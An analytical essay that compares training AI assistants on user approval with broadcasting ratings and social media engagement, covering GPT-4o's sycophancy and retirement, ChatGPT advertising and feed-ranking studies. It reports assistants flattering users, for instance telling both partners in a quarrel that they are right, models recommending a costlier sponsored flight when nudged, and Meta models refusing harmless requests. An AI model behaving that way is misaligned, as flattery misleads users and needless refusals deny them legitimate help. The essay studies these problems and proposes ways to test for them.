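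Reducing agreement can also make an assistant less accurate, because users are often right. Suppose users state 100 beliefs, 80 of them true. An assistant that accepts 95 percent of the true beliefs and 50 percent of the false ones judges 86 correctly (76 + 10). After training against sycophancy, those rates fall to 80 and 20 percent. The assistant now accepts fewer false beliefs, but it judges only 80 of the 100 correctly (64 + 16). A good test therefore needs many cases where the user is right.

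Meta had a comparable problem with caution. The fifth and sixth versions of its model refused more than 30 percent of harmless requests in internal tests, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overcautious safety training. Later versions refused around 20 percent.

### Taking away GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempts to withdraw GPT-4o tested whether a company can remove something that some users love. OpenAI staff credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. People involved in training it told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Greek news site To Vima, that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates. This training may help explain why GPT-4o stayed sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

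In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman told them, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In an October question-and-answer session, Altman acknowledged that the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it for the time being.

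In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February. It said that traffic had dwindled and only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, and the Journal at possibly hundreds of thousands. The percentage is a poor measure of demand, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new conversation.

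People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also wanted to move users to safer models because it had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing that involved ChatGPT users. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said that most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for much of the period, so it would probably appear in many of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

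Some users believed the model had saved them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of suicide and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its retirement, and some tried to build their own copies. We can't tell from petitions whether these people were better off with GPT-4o, or from lawsuits how many people it harmed. The Journal's reporters thought the model's tendency to form emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging people caused both the affection and the harm.

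Many of these users found the newer GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged close relationships with the assistant. OpenAI responded with settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of tones such as "friendly". These settings are a sensible way to change an assistant's manner without changing its judgment, since an assistant can be kind while telling someone that they are wrong. They will not satisfy people who liked GPT-4o for taking their side.

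OpenAI did decide to retire a model that users loved, partly because of the risk of harm. But by then the model had been behind a paywall for six months, few people still used it, and the company was facing lawsuits. When OpenAI had tried to remove it in August 2025, far more people were using it, and the company gave in within days.

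## How far can broadcasting serve as evidence about assistants?

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after its users protested, much as NBC renewed *Star Trek* in 1968 after a letter-writing campaign by viewers. Such parallels are easy to find, but they count as evidence only if the causes of the result in broadcasting also operate in assistants, and in some respects they don't.

### One programme for millions, one answer for each person

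A broadcaster has to show everyone the same program, which is why all three channels in Steiner's model showed comedy. An assistant can write a sonnet for one person and repair a spreadsheet for another, so people with less common requests don't have to go without. The broadcasting record is therefore too pessimistic on this point.

Broadcasting history understates the risk of flattery by assistants. If a husband and wife quarrel about money and both call a radio host for advice on the air, the host has to side with one of them or with neither. An assistant that talks to each of them separately can tell both that they are right and get a thumbs-up from each. No programme could do this for a mass audience, so ninety years of ratings provide very little evidence about how strongly people respond to praise written for them alone.

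Programmes were also public, so Minow could invite broadcasters to watch their own stations for a day and see what everybody else saw. Nobody outside OpenAI can read a day of ChatGPT's conversations. A fault that affects a small group of users may therefore last much longer than a bad programme would.

Companies still train one model, or a handful, for all their users, so an assistant's manner is still pulled somewhat toward the average. Caoui found that people's tastes in answers differ mainly over style, but Steiner's prediction seems to hold only weakly here. Rivals' styles should converge if they all chased the same typical voter, yet OpenAI's models became easier to read over time while Anthropic's became more complex. Models from OpenAI and Google both grew more assertive, as one would expect from voters' dislike of tentative answers, but Anthropic's hardly changed.

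### Guessing and training

Producers often guessed wrong about why a programme had succeeded, and local stations could go on believing for decades that crime stories kept viewers watching. Training an assistant on user approval doesn't depend on anyone's theory of what people like, and an A/B test can show within a week that a belief about users' immediate reactions is mistaken.

But producers' clumsiness also protected viewers, because producers could try only a few ideas a year and so missed most of the ways to raise a rating without making a better programme. Suppose, as in the preference model example, that scores combine true quality and random error in equal measure. If a network picks the highest-scoring of 30 pilots, that pilot's quality is on average 1.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and error raises its score by the same amount. For the highest-scoring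 of a million answers, both figures are about 3.4.

The larger search finds both better answers and larger errors. It becomes dangerous when the behavior that inflates the score also hurts the user, as excessive agreement does.

Companies can also fix assistants faster than networks can fix their programming. OpenAI replaced its April 2025 update within days, while a network that has commissioned a poor season may be stuck with it for months. But a model can learn to mislead people without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The producers and contestants of *Twenty-One* knew they were cheating, and any of the contestants could have refused or talked.

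### Checking the answer

The broadcasting record is a poor guide to what training will do on tasks where a computer can verify the result, such as mathematics and coding. As Caoui explains, developers can base the reward for these tasks on correctness instead of human judgment. A computer program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. Producers of comedy and drama had no such measure, because their shows have no correct version.

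Broadcasting is a better guide to much of what people ask assistants, such as whether to leave a job, because a developer can't check the answer as it could check the date of a battle. Research that Caoui cites found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 to over 70 percent of ChatGPT's total, and that most conversations involved help with writing, practical guidance or looking for information.

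News is the closest broadcasting equivalent because reports contain facts that anybody can check, but a station's rating didn't measure whether it got them right. Being able to check an assistant's answer matters only if the developer includes the check in the reward and gives it enough weight. Even then, it may not prevent flattery in other answers. One model that Yang and colleagues studied sided with users' opinions more often after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

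### Who does the counting

Networks sold their audiences to advertisers, who had good reason to distrust the networks' own figures, so outside firms counted the audiences. Napoli notes that academics and policy makers have used the same ratings, though academics have trouble getting access to them. No customer pays OpenAI according to the number of thumbs-up it receives, so nobody has needed an independent count.

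This removes a familiar kind of gaming, because a company has no reason to bribe its own users to mislead its own engineers. But a company can still fool itself, and outsiders don't have the figures they would need to notice.

ChatGPT now has advertisers, who want some numbers checked. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI works with more than a dozen outside measurement firms. One of them reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each new customer it gained through ChatGPT than it paid on average through paid search. These firms measure what the advertisements sell and have no reason to check the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

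According to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026), OpenAI's system writes the queries it uses to match advertisements, and even advertisers can't see them. Some of this secrecy protects users, who would not want advertisers to read their conversations. It also leaves OpenAI as the only source on the advertising's other effects. In March 2026 the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures.

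### Who pays

American commercial broadcasters relied on advertising, while OpenAI at first relied on subscriptions and business customers. In October 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" and said it set users' incentives against the company's, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026).

OpenAI turned to this last resort sixteen months later. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 9 February that logged-in American adults would see ads if they used the free version or Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out in return for fewer messages.

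ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and advertising was available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of countries at 83. In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer said that advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). That rate followed a Cyber Monday spike and may not last.

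Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year is $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, as much as the advertising shown to 96 average users. For now, OpenAI loses more revenue when one subscriber leaves than when dozens of free users do.

Advertising changes how much an extra message is worth to the company. Suppose an answer costs 0.2 cents to produce and the advertisements beside it earn 0.5 cents on average. A free user who sends 1,000 messages a month brings in a profit of $3, and one who sends 2,000 brings in $6. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $18 after 1,000 messages but only $16 after 2,000. The company therefore wants free users to send more messages, but it wants subscribers to be satisfied enough to renew.

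OpenAI has promised not to act on that incentive. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements don't influence answers and that the company doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects the advertisements and another writes the replies.

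Critics worry about more direct interference. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how people could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its maker trained it to earn advertising revenue. Models will promote a sponsor when told to. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), an earlier study gently nudged 23 models toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* itself found that a user's short request for a table could prevent such recommendations in twelve models. Neither result suggests that OpenAI gives ChatGPT instructions of this kind.

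The quiz-show precedent is weak evidence about assistants. Revlon could give orders to the producers of *The $64,000 Question* because it paid for the whole programme. ChatGPT has 100,000 advertisers, and none of them has that sort of power over it.

Usage is a more likely route, because a company can keep the two systems apart and still release whichever model people use most. OpenAI has set targets for how many people return each day, and its promise about the time people spend doesn't cover that number.

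This pressure can exist without advertising, however. The GPT-4o update that flattered users came out almost ten months before ChatGPT carried its first advertisement. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement, and that the company then spent months looking for safer ways to raise it. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but his account matches what OpenAI employees told the New York Times.

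Refusing advertisements doesn't solve the problem either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies promising no advertisements, in its case for Claude, yet Claude's users still gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their judgment. Subscriptions, which helped small audiences in television, can also reward a company for users' unhealthy attachment to an assistant. OpenAI, for example, brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

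The pressure on OpenAI may be changing again. As it prepares to go public, the company reportedly wants its staff to focus more on short-term revenue than on gaining users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). It could seek that revenue by showing more advertisements per conversation or by giving users more reasons to subscribe, and the two approaches would have different effects on what the model learns.

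### Is social media the closer precedent?

A social media feed shares most of the features that separate an assistant from a television channel. It differs for each person, software adjusts it constantly, and the company that runs it keeps the data. Researchers have also compared what a feed shows people with what those people say they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, share, linger and so on. For each participant, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these posts in random order, without being told which list each came from. They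 rated the emotions in each post and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical post chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68 percent of the chronological posts. The posts it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers thinking worse of that side.

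Participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to chronological posts overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political posts less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). But Twitter's randomised trials had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Together, these results come close to showing directly that engagement and approval can diverge, which the broadcasting record only suggests.

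Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same posts, ranked by what each participant had said they wanted. This list was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

This second result may matter more for assistants, because a thumbs-up is more like the participants' stated preferences than like lingering over a post. A company that switched from optimizing for engagement to optimizing for approval could expect less material that people dislike, and perhaps more that tells them they are right.

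The study was limited to one moment, and each participant's third list drew on only about 20 posts, half of which the algorithm had picked. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Another team changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility, so the short-term reactions may not last.

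YouTube offers a longer case, though most of the evidence comes from the company itself. In 2012 it began to recommend videos by how long people watched them instead of by clicks. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five. Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict the ratings the others would have given.

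Goodrow also reported that when YouTube recommended fewer salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. That supports the old suspicion that sensational material drives viewers away in the long run. It doesn't show what the surveys achieved, because YouTube made that change by demoting certain videos. YouTube has published no trial comparing viewers' welfare with and without the survey-based ranking. The surveys also have the same weakness as the BBC's appreciation scores, because people can only rate what they have just watched. Most ranking still relies on engagement rather than on such surveys, since platforms, as Milli and colleagues note, rarely observe what users say they want.

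Social media is a better precedent than broadcasting for software that learns from individual reactions. But a feed chooses among posts written by people, who adapt their writing to suit the ranking, as producers adapted their shows to suit ratings. An assistant writes its own answers, so training can produce a sentence that no human would have thought of posting. Broadcasting is more useful on audits, advertisers and rival ratings firms, because there are decades of public disputes about them, whereas social media companies have kept most of their measurements private.

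### What a precedent can prove

Whichever precedent one prefers, there are few cases, and they are not independent. The three American networks bought the same ratings and copied one another's hits, so all three doing something is only slightly stronger evidence than one doing it.

The cases people remember are also unusual. Suppose 100 media companies used an audience measure to guide their decisions, and 30 ran into serious trouble. If historians wrote about 24 of those 30 but only 7 of the other 70, the troubled companies would make up 77 percent of the recorded cases.

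People usually choose a historical lesson after they know the outcome. Anyone looking for a precedent for Meta's 27 private tests on Arena can cite NBC's misspelling of its newscast's title, but probably no one who read about the misspelling in 2017 could have predicted the tests. The record is also large enough to support opposing views. Someone who favours outside audits can cite the ratings firms that closed after the hearings in Congress, and an opponent can cite the nineteen months in which the industry kept using Nielsen's unaccredited figures.

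Broadcasting also had no control group, because no American commercial network went without ratings while its competitors used them. The BBC comes closest, but it also had a licence fee, a public duty and, for years, no rival, so nobody can say which of these accounts for the difference in its programmes.

The broadcasting record should therefore change beliefs about assistants only modestly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that heavy training on approval harms users. If the record is one and a half times as likely when such training harms users as when it doesn't, that chance should rise to 60 percent. An experiment on assistants with a result nine times as likely when the training harms users would raise it from 50 to 90 percent.

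Rates measured in broadcasting do not carry over to assistants. The gap between commercial and public channels in the European comparison of news depends on newsrooms, channels and national habits, so it cannot be used to estimate how much advertisements would change an assistant's behavior.

Mechanisms found in broadcasting can inform the study of assistants, because researchers can test whether they also operate there. To test Hamilton's account of advertisers paying for violence, for example, they could compare an assistant's answers before and after it starts carrying advertising. OpenAI's launch of advertising reached the United States in February and Britain in August. If the company uses the same model in both countries, comparing them would not reveal a change in how it trains that model, because the change would reach both at the same time.

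For a cleaner test, a researcher could describe disputes like the quarrelling couple's twice, once from each side, and count how often the assistant tells both people they are right. Repeating the test on versions trained with and without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would show how much of this habit comes from training on approval.
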